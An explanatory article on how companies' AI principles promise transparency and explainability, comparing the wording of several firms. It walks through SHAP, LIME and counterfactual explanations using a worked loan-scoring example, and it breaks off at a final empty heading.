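# Corporate promises to explain AI: what companies commit to, and how transparency should vary with the application and the user

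## What are corporate AI principles, and what counts as explaining an AI system?

Corporate AI principles, often grouped under the name "responsible AI", are public statements of the values a company wants its work on artificial intelligence to follow. Most include fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Most also promise that the company will be transparent about its AI systems and explain how they work, usually to a degree it calls appropriate to the use and the audience. Banks, telephone companies, medical equipment makers and software firms make this promise, as do the developers of the largest AI models.

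A company's promise to explain its AI commits it to different things depending on what "explain" means. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, and an applicant it refuses asks for an explanation. The bank could tell her that a computer model took part in the decision. It could describe how the system works in general, including that it scores applicants on income, debts and repayment history and learned its scoring from the records of past borrowers. It could tell her why it refused her but lent to her neighbour. Or it could tell her who can review the refusal and how to reach that person. A bank that gave her only one of these answers could truthfully say that it had explained something.

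Transparency, the broader term, means making information about an AI system available, from the fact that it is being used to how its makers built and tested it and what its limits are. All of the bank's possible answers are forms of transparency. Explainability, the narrower term, is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for what the system does or did. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, and a local explanation describes why it produced one particular output. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses "Why did my loan get rejected?" as its stock example of a local question. Answers to that question do not explain the whole system. A global explanation does not answer the local question either. An applicant who learns that the model weighs debt heavily still does not know whether debt was the reason for her rejection.

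The answer about who can reopen the case concerns people and procedures rather than the model. *Transparency and Explainability*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, calls this a "responsibility explanation". It covers who is accountable at each stage, whom to contact for a human review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. A bank can provide all of this even if nobody there can work out why the model scored her as it did.

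Usage is less settled than these definitions suggest. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explainability concerns "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability concerns "why". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, defines explainability as "why" and then as "how" in the same guide for policymakers (ITI, 2022). The Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021), by the philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler, counts a system as explainable only if its owner can offer an explanation that people can understand as justifying the decision. Two companies that promise explainability can therefore owe the applicant quite different explanations.

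Four roles matter in deciding who owes an explanation. The company that built the scoring model is the developer, and the bank, which uses the model in its lending, is the deployer. The loan officer who reads the score is the user. The applicant is the affected person, someone about whom others make an AI-assisted decision, whether or not she uses the system herself. The roles can overlap, since some banks build their own models and an applicant who applies through a bank's chatbot is also a user. European law calls the developer the "provider", and the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. That article of the EU's AI Act contains 68 definitions but does not define the affected person, although its definition of "AI literacy" uses the phrase.

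These roles matter for the promise because one firm may have the duty to explain a system while another has the knowledge to do so. A bank that buys its model can explain its decisions only as well as the supplier's information allows. The supplier does not know how every customer will use the product. ITI concludes from this that only the deployer should have to make disclosures to consumers. That conclusion favors developers, some of whom are ITI members, but the point about unforeseeable uses is fair.

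### Why learned models are harder to explain than written rules

Suppose the bank used no AI and its lending manual had a rule to refuse anyone whose monthly debts exceed 40% of income. The reason for a refusal would exist before anyone applied, in words that somebody chose and could defend. To explain the refusal, the bank would read out the rule.

A learned model contains no such sentence. During training, a computer program adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes many millions of them, until its predictions fit what past borrowers did. Nobody at the bank chooses these numbers, and most of them mean nothing alone. The weight of one fact can also depend on several others, so the same debt can count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. Basl and Sandler note that some systems are so complex that even data scientists cannot determine precisely how inputs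 become outputs.

Some learned models avoid this difficulty. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation directly. One example is a scorecard that adds points for steady income and subtracts them for missed payments, with the points learned from data by a computer. Such models may be less accurate. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a commentary by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that reducing the variables to a set people can understand could give worse results in complex problems. The OECD says only that this may happen with some types of system, so a company that cites the commentary still has to show that its own system is one of them.

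Whether one decision is easier to explain than the whole model depends on the sort of explanation. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a global account is often impossible for complex models, while local analysis is feasible "in somewhat sound ways". But another sort of explanation identifies the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows mathematically that, for neural networks and decision trees, this set is computationally harder to find for a single decision than for the whole model.

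Even with better tools, an accurate explanation of a decision may not justify it. Suppose the model has learned from old records that people who apply at three in the morning repay a little less often. The bank could accurately tell the applicant that the hour of her application counted against her. She would then know how the system reached its score, but the bank would not have given her a reason she had to accept. This is why Basl and Sandler distinguish understanding a system's inferences from justifying its decisions.

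### How company principles arose

Companies began to publish AI principles at about the time they began to sell systems that learn. In 2016, large technology firms including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, whose members commit to a common set of tenets. IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented the company's principles at the World Economic Forum in January 2017. In the announcement, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, IBM wrote that, unlike older software, the new systems "are not simply programmed, they learn". It promised to make clear when and for what purposes it applied AI, as well as the main sources of data and the training methods. The promise does not cover the reasons for individual decisions, so it would be of little help to an applicant refused by such a system.

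Google followed in 2018, while its employees were protesting against its part in Project Maven, a US military AI project. Public Seminar (2024) credits Google with leading the trend, which seems to conflict with IBM's earlier date. It describes companies' principles from these years as mostly abstract lists, used to assure customers and the public that the companies would build only beneficial AI.

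Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, slightly more than government agencies had. No principle appeared in every document, but transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, ahead of justice and fairness in 68.

The figure of 73 covers very different kinds of promise. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it mentioned explainability, interpretability, understandability, communication or disclosure, among other terms, so a promise to label chatbots and a promise to give reasons for refused loans would both count. The documents also varied in what they wanted organisations to reveal, including the use of AI, source code, data, limitations, possible impact and investments in AI. Data protection offices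 and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, in which an outsider inspects the system, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) identified 24 firms that build their own AI and had committed themselves to principles, 19 in explicit statements and the rest by joining the Partnership on AI. They included Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, Philips, SAP, Google and Microsoft. All of the 19 except the British software firm Sage mentioned transparency or explainability. But de Laat could not tell from the wording whether a company meant to explain how its system produces predictions, show which facts mattered in a specific prediction, or tell people what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. The last of these, called a counterfactual explanation, is the one a refused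 borrower could most easily act on.

More companies have published principles since, but the pace has slowed. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), a non-profit that ranks companies, found that 77 of 200 influential technology companies disclose AI principles, up from 52 in 2023. The Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before, and that Oracle, Spotify and Uber still had none.

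### The OECD's template

The closest thing to a shared text behind these promises comes from governments. In May 2019 the OECD, which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in 2024, includes a principle on transparency and explainability. The principle applies to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life cycle, including developers and deployers. It asks them for information that is meaningful, "appropriate to the context" and in line with what is currently technically possible.

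The principle gives four purposes for this information, which closely match the bank's possible answers. People should have a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do. They should know when they are dealing with one, including at work. People affected by an output should be able to understand it from plain information about the data, factors or logic that led to it. People harmed by an output should have the information they need to challenge it.

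The condition "appropriate to the context" applies to the whole list. A second condition applies to the plain information about data, factors and logic, which companies should give only "where feasible and useful". This gives companies the most room to refuse the information that comes closest to answering "why me?" The clause on challenging an output lacks this second condition. Read literally, it requires a bank to equip the applicant to contest the result even if the bank finds it infeasible to give her reasons. It is not obvious how she could do that without knowing what went into the score, although she could at least ask a person to look again.

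In its commentary, the OECD makes the flexible phrases somewhat more specific. It says that disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction, and that the right form of explanation depends on, among other things, how much the outcome matters. A company explaining an outcome may consider giving the main factors in the decision, the factors that settled it, the data or logic behind it, or the reason a similar-looking case ended differently. The company chooses which of these to give. The applicant cannot enforce the text against the bank in court, because an OECD recommendation is not legally binding. It is a political commitment by the governments that adhere to it, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out.

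### Tailoring or escape clause

There are good reasons to vary explanations with the application and the user. A listener doesn't need to know why a music service played one song before another, while a regulator checking a lending model for discrimination needs far more detail than a borrower could use. NIST says information should fit a person's role and knowledge, and suggests that developers and deployers adjust their practices proportionately when life and liberty are at stake. ITI goes further and tells policymakers that "not all AI systems need to be explainable", because for many low-risk uses the requirement would add burden with little benefit.

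Medicine shows that a standard can vary with context and still be binding. Basl and Sandler compare AI principles with informed consent, the rule that patients and research subjects must agree to what others do to them. The rule requires different things in an emergency ward and an ordinary clinic, but its three conditions stay the same: the patient receives the relevant information, understands it and decides freely. Review boards, hospital ethics committees and professional bodies have spent decades working out what each condition requires in practice. A doctor who skips one cannot justify it simply by appealing to context.

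Company principles mostly lack these mechanisms. The company that makes the promise usually also decides what is appropriate, and it may decide only after someone complains. Critics call principles that serve appearances "ethics washing", and de Laat tested that charge. He cleared about three of the largest firms, mainly because they had built and openly released software tools for putting the principles into practice. This is evidence of effort by a few big developers, but it doesn't establish what the bank owes the applicant.

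An honest promise to tailor explanations needs words like "appropriate", so those words alone don't show that it is an escape clause. Suppose one bank promises only explanations "appropriate to the context". Another promises every refused applicant the main factors in the decision and the name of someone who can reverse it, promises its regulator the test results, and says openly that it will not explain how its spam filter sorts the mail. Both banks vary the explanation with the application and the person, but only the second bank's promise is specific enough for a customer to tell if the bank breaks it.

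## What exactly do companies promise to explain, and to whom?

Some companies that promise transparency commit only to disclosing that they use AI. Others promise to describe the system, and a few promise to explain individual results. Suppose a phone company refuses a woman a contract after an AI system scores her as a credit risk. Depending on what the company promised, she could ask whether it used AI, how the system works, or why she got that score.

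In its *Guiding Principles on Trusted AI Ethics* (2019), the Nordic telecom operator Telia promises to strive to "proactively explain the use of AI in our operations". A clear notice on its website that credit checks involve AI would probably be enough to keep this promise to a customer whose credit it checks.

At the Norwegian operator Telenor she could ask for more. Telenor promises information about how its systems "generate a specific output or arrive at a decision", and it sees a particular need for explanations when AI systems make decisions that affect fundamental rights. She might have to argue that a phone contract touches such a right. Telenor also requires a trained human to take the final decision wherever the effect on human values would be significant, so in those cases it could reply that no AI system "made" the decision. The promise to explain a "specific output" seems to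 cover such cases, since a credit score is an output even when an employee signs the refusal. Telefónica's *AI Principles of Telefonica* (2018) avoided the problem by covering systems that "take, or support, decisions".

Swisscom's *AI Ethics Principles* would entitle an applicant refused because of an AI score to know that she was the subject of an AI system and to contest the refusal. She should also get "reasonable details" of how the method works and why Swisscom chose it over the alternatives. But Swisscom does not promise her the reasons for her own score. The closest provision is a right to seek justification for an AI decision about "a human subpopulation", which seems to mean a group rather than a single applicant.

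Companies that sell AI to other businesses mostly promise to describe the product. Philips, the Dutch maker of medical equipment, says it is transparent about which functions use AI and about "their capabilities and limitations". The *AI Principles* of Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch supplier of software and information for professionals, concern whether users can understand the system. In *Principles and approach*, Microsoft states the whole principle as "AI systems should be understandable" and then asks how to ensure that people correctly understand what a system can do. A Microsoft training course, *Understand Responsible AI*, adds that users should know what a system is for, how it works and what its limitations are.

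A description of a product can miss flaws in what its model has learned. In Philips' *Five guiding principles for responsible use of AI in healthcare* (2020), Henk van Houten, then the company's chief technology officer, described a model that researchers trained in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, but they had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who knew only that the software used AI, and how accurate it was overall, would have had no reason to suspect this. She would have needed to see that asthma was lowering a patient's risk score. Philips promises to disclose limitations, but it can disclose only those it has found.

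IBM comes close to promising to give the reasons for a result. Its principles state that technology companies must be clear about "what went into their algorithm's recommendations", which presumably includes IBM, and an IBM design guide adds that if companies can't explain this, "their systems shouldn't be on the market". But the things IBM says it "will make clear" are still mainly those it promised in 2017, namely its use of AI and the data and training behind it. On individual conclusions, it promises only to make clear its "firm support" for policies that ensure people understand them. An earlier IBM leaflet did not include this statement of support.

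RELX, the British group that owns the science publisher Elsevier and the legal database LexisNexis, aimed in its 2022 principles for "an appropriate level of transparency for each application and use-case". The current version, *Responsible AI Principles*, adds explanations of individual outputs "where appropriate".

The table sets these promises beside the later versions from Google and Telefónica.

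| Company | What it offers to explain | Who receives it | Verb | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Use of AI, main data sources, training methods | Nobody named | "will make clear" | "major" sources |
| Google, 2018 | "Explanations", of what is unclear | "People" | "will design" | "relevant" |
| Google, 2025 | Nothing | Nobody | None | None |
| Microsoft | The system's capabilities | "People" | "should" | None |
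| Telia Company | Use of AI | Customers, employees, other stakeholders | "strive" | Best practice and "relevant standards" |
| Telenor | Use of AI, how a system reaches an output or decision | Everyone affected | "provide" | "risk-based and context-aware" |
| Philips | Which functions use AI, their capabilities and limits | Nobody named | "are transparent" | None |
| Swisscom | Use of AI, the method, known risks | The person subject to the system; the public, for risks | "must", "should" | "reasonable details", trade secrets |
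| Wolters Kluwer | The system | Users | "aims" | "sufficient" |
| Telefónica, 2018 | Use of AI, kinds of data, logic of decisions | People who interact with it; for the logic, the company | "will", "guarantee" | "adequate to the application area" |
| Telefónica, 2024 | Use of AI, how systems work, reasons for results | People who interact with it; for the reasons, the company | "try", "strive" | "fair balance" with performance |
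| RELX, current | How products work, some outputs | Users and other stakeholders | "can explain", "focus on" | "appropriate", "where appropriate" |

### Users, affected people and the company itself

Many of these companies never mention the person the decision is about. Wolters Kluwer, for example, promises explanations to the user, who would typically be a professional such as a doctor or an accountant. The patient or taxpayer gets an explanation only if the professional passes one on.

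This matters most in policing. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a RELX company, sells investigation tools to criminal justice agencies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Principles for Criminal Justice Solutions* promises a level of visibility that depends on how an agency uses a tool and who relies on it. An investigator may need to see how the tool linked two people, an analyst may need to see how it ranked the information, and an agency's leader may need to know who must oversee it. These examples are carefully tailored, and the company also holds that decisions should never rest on conclusions that nobody can examine. But the examples leave out the person under investigation, who has the most to lose from a false link.

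Telenor promises information to the widest audience: all affected stakeholders, which it defines to include anyone a system affects "directly or indirectly". Swisscom uses "user" to mean someone who is "the subject of an AI system", so its promise also covers a refused applicant.

In its 2018 principles, Telefónica promised explanations mainly to itself. Where decisions significantly affected people's lives, it wrote, "we will ensure we understand the logic behind the conclusions". A company that keeps this promise could tell an applicant why it refused her, but it has not promised to do so. The promise is still useful to her, because an employee who reviews her case can correct a bad reason only if someone in the company can find out what the reason was.

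### From "guarantee" to "try"

The verb in each promise determines what would count as breaking it. IBM says it "will make clear" when it applies AI, so a single undisclosed use would be a breach. Telia says it "strives" to explain, so a critic would have to show that it did not try. Telenor and Philips use the present tense, so they are claiming to do these things already, and an outsider could find that claim false. RELX says it "can explain", which leaves open when it will. It also permits closed models, whose inner workings people cannot inspect, so its explanations may have to be limited to a product's purpose, inputs and reliability.

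Companies tend to commit most firmly to the disclosures that are easiest to make. Swisscom says it "must" tell people that AI is involved but only "should" explain the method. IBM commits firmly to disclosing its use of AI and its training data, but much less firmly to explaining individual conclusions. Telenor is an exception, because it states flatly that it provides information about how systems reach decisions. The general pattern is understandable, since any company can label a chatbot but may be unable to reconstruct why a complex model produced a particular score.

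Telefónica has weakened its 2018 promise to explain AI. It had undertaken to "guarantee a level of understanding adequate to the application area", with a stricter rule for decisions that significantly affect people's lives. It applied both commitments to technology bought from others, and reserved a contractual right to verify what suppliers declared about their logic and data. *Telefonica Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2024) drops the stricter rule and says instead that "we try to comprehend the logic" behind a model's conclusions. The company now strives for explainable AI while keeping "a fair balance between performance and explainability".

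Telefónica presented the new version as a strengthened commitment in *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles*. The update did strengthen the commitment on the environment, which gained its own principle, but not the one on explanation. Telefónica cited the arrival of generative AI as one reason for the update. This may also explain the softer verbs, since a firm that uses large language models can hardly guarantee that it understands their logic. But Telefónica could have kept the guarantee for decisions that significantly affect people's lives, and used only models it understood for those. The 2018 rule limited which models the company could choose, while the 2024 wording allows it to accept a less explainable model if the model performs well enough.

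Philips's 2020 transparency principle required the company to disclose how it had validated a product and who was responsible for the final decision. The current principle requires neither, but it adds disclosure of the product's limitations, and a separate principle keeps critical decisions open to review by qualified professionals. Dropping the validation disclosure is a loss for a hospital that wants to know whether a product will work on its own patients. Van Houten gave the example of heart disease, which typically affects people from India ten years earlier than people of European ancestry, so a system trained only on Europeans may miss its early signs in Indian patients.

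### What became of Google's promise

In 2018 Google promised to design AI systems that provide "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". It described its principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The promise could lead someone who lost out through an automated decision to expect a reason and a way to dispute it, but Google did not say which products or decisions it meant.

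A note dated 4 February 2025 at the top of that page now directs readers to a new version, Google's *Our AI Principles*. The passage closest to the 2018 sentence promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". It keeps feedback but drops explanations and appeal. The new principles also drop a separate promise of "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data", and the word "transparency" does not appear in them.

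Google has not publicly given a reason for this deletion. *Responsible AI*, the Google post that announced the revision, said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 now offered common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. The post does not mention explanations, and none of these points bears on whether a person should get one. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported a more dramatic deletion, the end of Google's pledge to stay out of weapons and surveillance, and did not mention explanations either.

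The new wording does not prove that Google's products explain less than they did. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company publishes model cards and other reports with essential information about how it created a model, what the model does and what it is for. But every reader gets the same model card, so a person cannot learn from it why a system treated her as it did, and it gives her no way to appeal. A user in a dispute with Google could once quote the old sentence, though Google might reply that it was too vague to be worth much. Google was also free to withdraw it without asking her.

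### Can anyone break a promise to be "appropriate"?

The best argument for flexible wording is that one company can sell very different products. RELX supplies scientists, doctors, lawyers, insurers and police forces, and no single rule would suit both an insurance score and a tool that suggests journal articles. Products differ in what should be explained as well as how much. Giving "the main factors in the decision" makes sense for a credit score but little sense for a chatbot's summary of a contract. Precise wording also goes out of date, as Telefónica's guarantee seems to have done.

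However, a customer may have no way to show that the company broke its word. Suppose the phone company tells the refused applicant that its system "considers many aspects of your financial situation". She complains that this is not an appropriate explanation, and the company replies that it thinks it is. To prove the company wrong, she would need a standard that existed before her complaint, and the principles do not contain one. Basl and Sandler argued more generally for the Atlantic Council that, without measurable commitments that guide action, broad principles amount to little more than "platitudes and 'ethics washing'".

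The objection is much stronger against some qualifiers than others. "Where appropriate", in RELX's current text, lets the company decide whether to explain an output at all, whereas "an appropriate level" at least implies some explanation. Wolters Kluwer ties "sufficient" to letting users understand the system and use it appropriately. A researcher could test that by giving the product to users and counting how many misread its output, although the company only "aims" at the result. Swisscom makes an exception for trade secrets, so a critic can ask whether a given detail really is one. Telia refers to "applicable industry best practice and relevant standards", which meant little in January 2019, four months before the OECD adopted its principles, but means more now that other bodies have published frameworks.

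Because applications and users vary, a company must decide case by case what to explain, but it could still publish its decisions. RELX says that during design it determines "what aspects of a solution require explanation, to whom, and how". Microsoft and SAP also settle such questions internally, Microsoft through its Responsible AI Standard and SAP through its risk levels. If a company published the answer for each product, it could keep its general principle flexible while giving "appropriate" a fixed meaning for that product, which customers could compare with the explanation they received.

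Companies have a reason to avoid precise public promises, which are easier to hold against them, sometimes in court. Even a company that explains its decisions well may have lawyers who prefer a vague word like "relevant". But a customer who has only the company's principles to go on should not assume much from them.

### What a checkable promise would name

A promise can be checked only if it specifies the system, the audience, the content, the timing and the exceptions. The phone company, for example, could promise: "When our credit-scoring system contributes to the refusal of a contract, we will write to the applicant within ten working days to tell her the main facts that counted against her and how to have an employee review the refusal. We will leave out only details that would help people commit identity fraud, and we will tell her if we have left anything out."

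An auditor could test this by reading the letters for a hundred randomly chosen refusals. The company could not excuse a missing letter by saying that the principle was meant for other systems or that the explanation went to the sales staff. Nor could it answer vaguely about "many aspects", reply a year later, or invoke secrecy without telling the applicant.

Swisscom comes closest to this. It specifies who must be told about the system and some of what they must be told, allows an exception, and requires a responsible team, role or person for each model. It also requires the risks it has identified and its measures against them to be public, which anyone could check. But its principles list no systems and set no deadline, and the phrase "reasonable details" gives the company considerable discretion.

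A promise can be easy to check and still offer little. Philips promises to disclose which functions use AI, and an inspector could test this fairly easily by comparing the product with its documentation, but the doctor would not have learned about asthma from that disclosure. The phone company's imaginary promise offers much more but is harder to keep, because the company can't truthfully write "the main facts that counted against her" unless it can find out which facts those were.

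## How can a company explain what its AI system did?

A company can explain a result exactly if its model is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. If the model is too complicated, the company can estimate how much each fact contributed, or rerun the model with different facts and see when the result changes. Chatbots and other systems built on language models can also write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be what produced the answers.

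Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible. If a bank told every refused applicant "your debts were too high", the explanation would be easy to understand but false for some of them.

### A model simple enough to follow

Take a bank that scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 0.5 + 0.04 × income − 0.06 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

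Income is yearly income in thousands, the debt ratio is debt payments as a percentage of income, and the last term is the number of recent missed payments. The bank lends to anyone who scores 0 or more. This is an interpretable scorecard, and a computer learned its four numbers from the records of past borrowers.

One applicant earns 40,000, has a debt ratio of 45 and has missed one payment. Her score is 0.5 + 1.6 − 2.7 − 0.8 = −1.4, and the bank refuses her. The bank could send her this sum, which is complete, but it wouldn't show what set her apart from other people, because everyone with debts loses points for them. The bank has to compare her with somebody to show that. The average applicant earns 45,000, has a debt ratio of 30 and has missed half a payment, which gives a score of 0.1. Her score is 1.5 lower, and the table divides that gap among income, debt and missed payments.

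| Fact | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 45 | 0.04 × (−5) | −0.2 |
| Debt ratio | 45 | 30 | −0.06 × 15 | −0.9 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 × 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | | −1.5 |

The bank could truthfully write that, compared with the average applicant, her debts lowered her score more than her income and her missed payment combined.

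### Dividing up the score of a more complicated model

A division like the one in the table is called a feature attribution. It was easy here because each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the others are. In many learned models, the effect of one fact depends on others. Suppose the bank's model also subtracts 0.6 from anyone who has both a debt ratio above 40 and at least one missed payment. The applicant's score falls to −2.0, and it is no longer obvious how much of that is due to her debts, because neither fact alone would have triggered the penalty.

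The usual solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used explanation method based on the Shapley value. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each fact as a player and the prediction as the payout.

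In its simplest form, the method starts with the average applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the score. If her debt ratio goes in before her missed payment, the whole penalty is assigned to the missed payment, and in the opposite order it is assigned to the debt ratio. The method averages over every possible order, so each fact is assigned half of the 0.6 penalty. The shares are now −0.2 for income, −1.2 for the debt ratio and −0.7 for the missed payment. They add up to −2.1, the change from the average applicant's score of 0.1 to her score of −2.0.

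As a formula, the share of fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of facts, *S* is any group of facts that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when the model has only the facts in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in score from adding *i* to *S*. For the debt ratio, the change is −0.9 when the missed payment is not yet in the group and −1.5 when it is. Each case covers half of the orders, so the average is −1.2.

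Lundberg and Lee justify this division by arguing that no other way of adding up shares has all three of these properties. The shares add up to the model's actual output. A missing fact gets no share. If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not go down. For a formula without combined effects, and with facts that vary independently, the Shapley share is the weight times the difference from the average, as in the first table.

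The calculation quickly becomes too long to do in full. Three facts form eight groups, and thirty form more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Practical tools therefore estimate the shares, often by assuming that the facts are unrelated.

### How attributions can mislead

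Each factor's share of the gap depends on whom the bank compares the applicant with. Under the first formula, without the penalty, the bank could compare her with someone who only just qualified. That person also earns 40,000 but has a debt ratio of 35 and no missed payments, and so scores exactly 0. Her income now accounts for none of the gap, her debts for 0.6 and her missed payment for 0.8. The missed payment has become the main reason for her refusal, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both answers are correct, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. If the bank tells her that debt was "the main reason" without naming the comparison, she can't check the statement, and the bank could choose whichever comparison gave the reason it preferred.

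Related facts cause a different problem. To leave a fact out, the method has to put something in its place, and if it ignores how facts go together, it may score implausible combinations of them. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this by using the average score of people who share the facts already known. But then a fact the model never uses can receive a share of the score. Suppose people in the applicant's postcode have more debt than most and score −0.2 on average, against 0.1 for everybody. Whenever the method adds the postcode first, the postcode gets the difference, −0.3. The bank could then tell her that her postcode counted against her, although the formula doesn't include it.

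*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another popular method. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. It generates many slightly different versions of the applicant's data and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, counting the versions closest to her real data most, and treats the facts with the largest weights in the formula as the important ones.

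The simple formula can miss what matters most to the applicant. With the penalty back in the model, LIME might generate only neighbors with debt ratios between 43 and 47, all above the threshold of 40. The fitted formula would then subtract 0.06 for each point of debt ratio and leave out the threshold. It would predict that cutting her debt ratio to 40 raises her score by 0.3, but her score would actually rise by 0.9 because she would also avoid the penalty. Someone has to decide how far away a neighbor can be. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also warns that the way LIME builds its explanations introduces uncertainty.

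LIME and SHAP can also disagree about the same refusal. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not generally produce Shapley values. Even with the bank's first formula, a careless reader of LIME's weights would rank the missed payment first, because one missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 and one point of debt ratio lowers it by only 0.06. But her debts have the largest Shapley share when she is compared with the average applicant. The weights measure how sensitive the score is to each fact, while the shares measure how much each fact contributed to the gap between her score and the average applicant's. If a bank reports only "importance", the applicant can't tell which of these it means.

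### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require dividing up the score. Under the first formula, the bank could tell the applicant that with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 35, she would have scored 0 and got the loan. The bank can check this by rerunning the model with those facts. The check works equally well on a model nobody understands, so a counterfactual can be exactly true even when every attribution is an estimate.

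However, there are usually many counterfactuals. The applicant would also have qualified with a debt ratio of about 21, or with an income of 75,000. Clearing the missed payment alone would not have been enough, since it would have brought her score only to −0.6. The bank has to choose which changes to tell her about, and the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for her. She can't undo a missed payment, for example, and can only wait for it to leave her record. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this objection with a similar loan and notes that the "minimal" change may differ from person to person.

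The income figure is also misleading because it assumes that her debt ratio would stay at 45 while her income nearly doubled, which could only happen if her debt payments nearly doubled too. If her payments stayed the same, her debt ratio would fall as her income rose, and she would qualify at about 56,000. Telling her that she needs 75,000 would therefore be bad advice, even though it is correct under the formula. Any counterfactual may also be wrong by next year, since the bank may have retrained its model.

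### Should a company use only models it can explain?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that companies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain complicated ones. She writes that after-the-fact explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one.

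Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, which American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use no racial information beyond what age and criminal history carry, so the simple model could imitate its scores without working the same way. She is right that ProPublica's evidence didn't show what COMPAS calculates. But a system can treat Black defendants worse on average without using race, so her reply doesn't rule out that COMPAS does.

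COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The three rules are short enough that a defendant could spot a mistake in them. With 130 factors, if 1% of entries were mistyped, more than half of the forms would contain at least one error. Rudin adds that COMPAS's documentation suggests people could understand it if its owner did not keep it secret.

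Lundberg and Lee write that the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from models that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin agrees when the data are images. She says deep learning, which uses large neural networks, has brought major gains there, though she thinks developers can make those models somewhat interpretable without making them less accurate. She disagrees when the data are a table of meaningful facts, like those in a loan application. When she helped predict failures in New York's power grid, the competing methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of method did.

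In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) take a middle position and advise developers to prefer interpretable models whenever performance allows. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and can't explain its diagnoses, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can, and say that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. At those error rates, though, insisting on the doctor would mean accepting a large increase in errors, 13 more wrong diagnoses for every hundred patients, in order to get explanations.

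Rudin's evidence suggests that the bank, by contrast, would lose little accuracy by using a scorecard, and she names credit scoring as a field where simple models may be just as accurate. She also proposes that any organization introducing a complicated model should have to report how accurate an interpretable one would have been. A company could publish this comparison without waiting for a law. If the difference in accuracy were tiny, the company would have trouble justifying a system that can give refused applicants only estimates of why they were refused.

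Companies that use AI on images have fewer good options for explaining its results. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide written mainly for smaller firms, describes a factory that has to explain why its inspection system rejected a part. The usual tool is a saliency map, which highlights the area of the picture that most affected the result. The map could show that the system reacted to one edge of the part, but not whether it reacted to a crack or a harmless shadow there. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

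### Sources, confidence and logs

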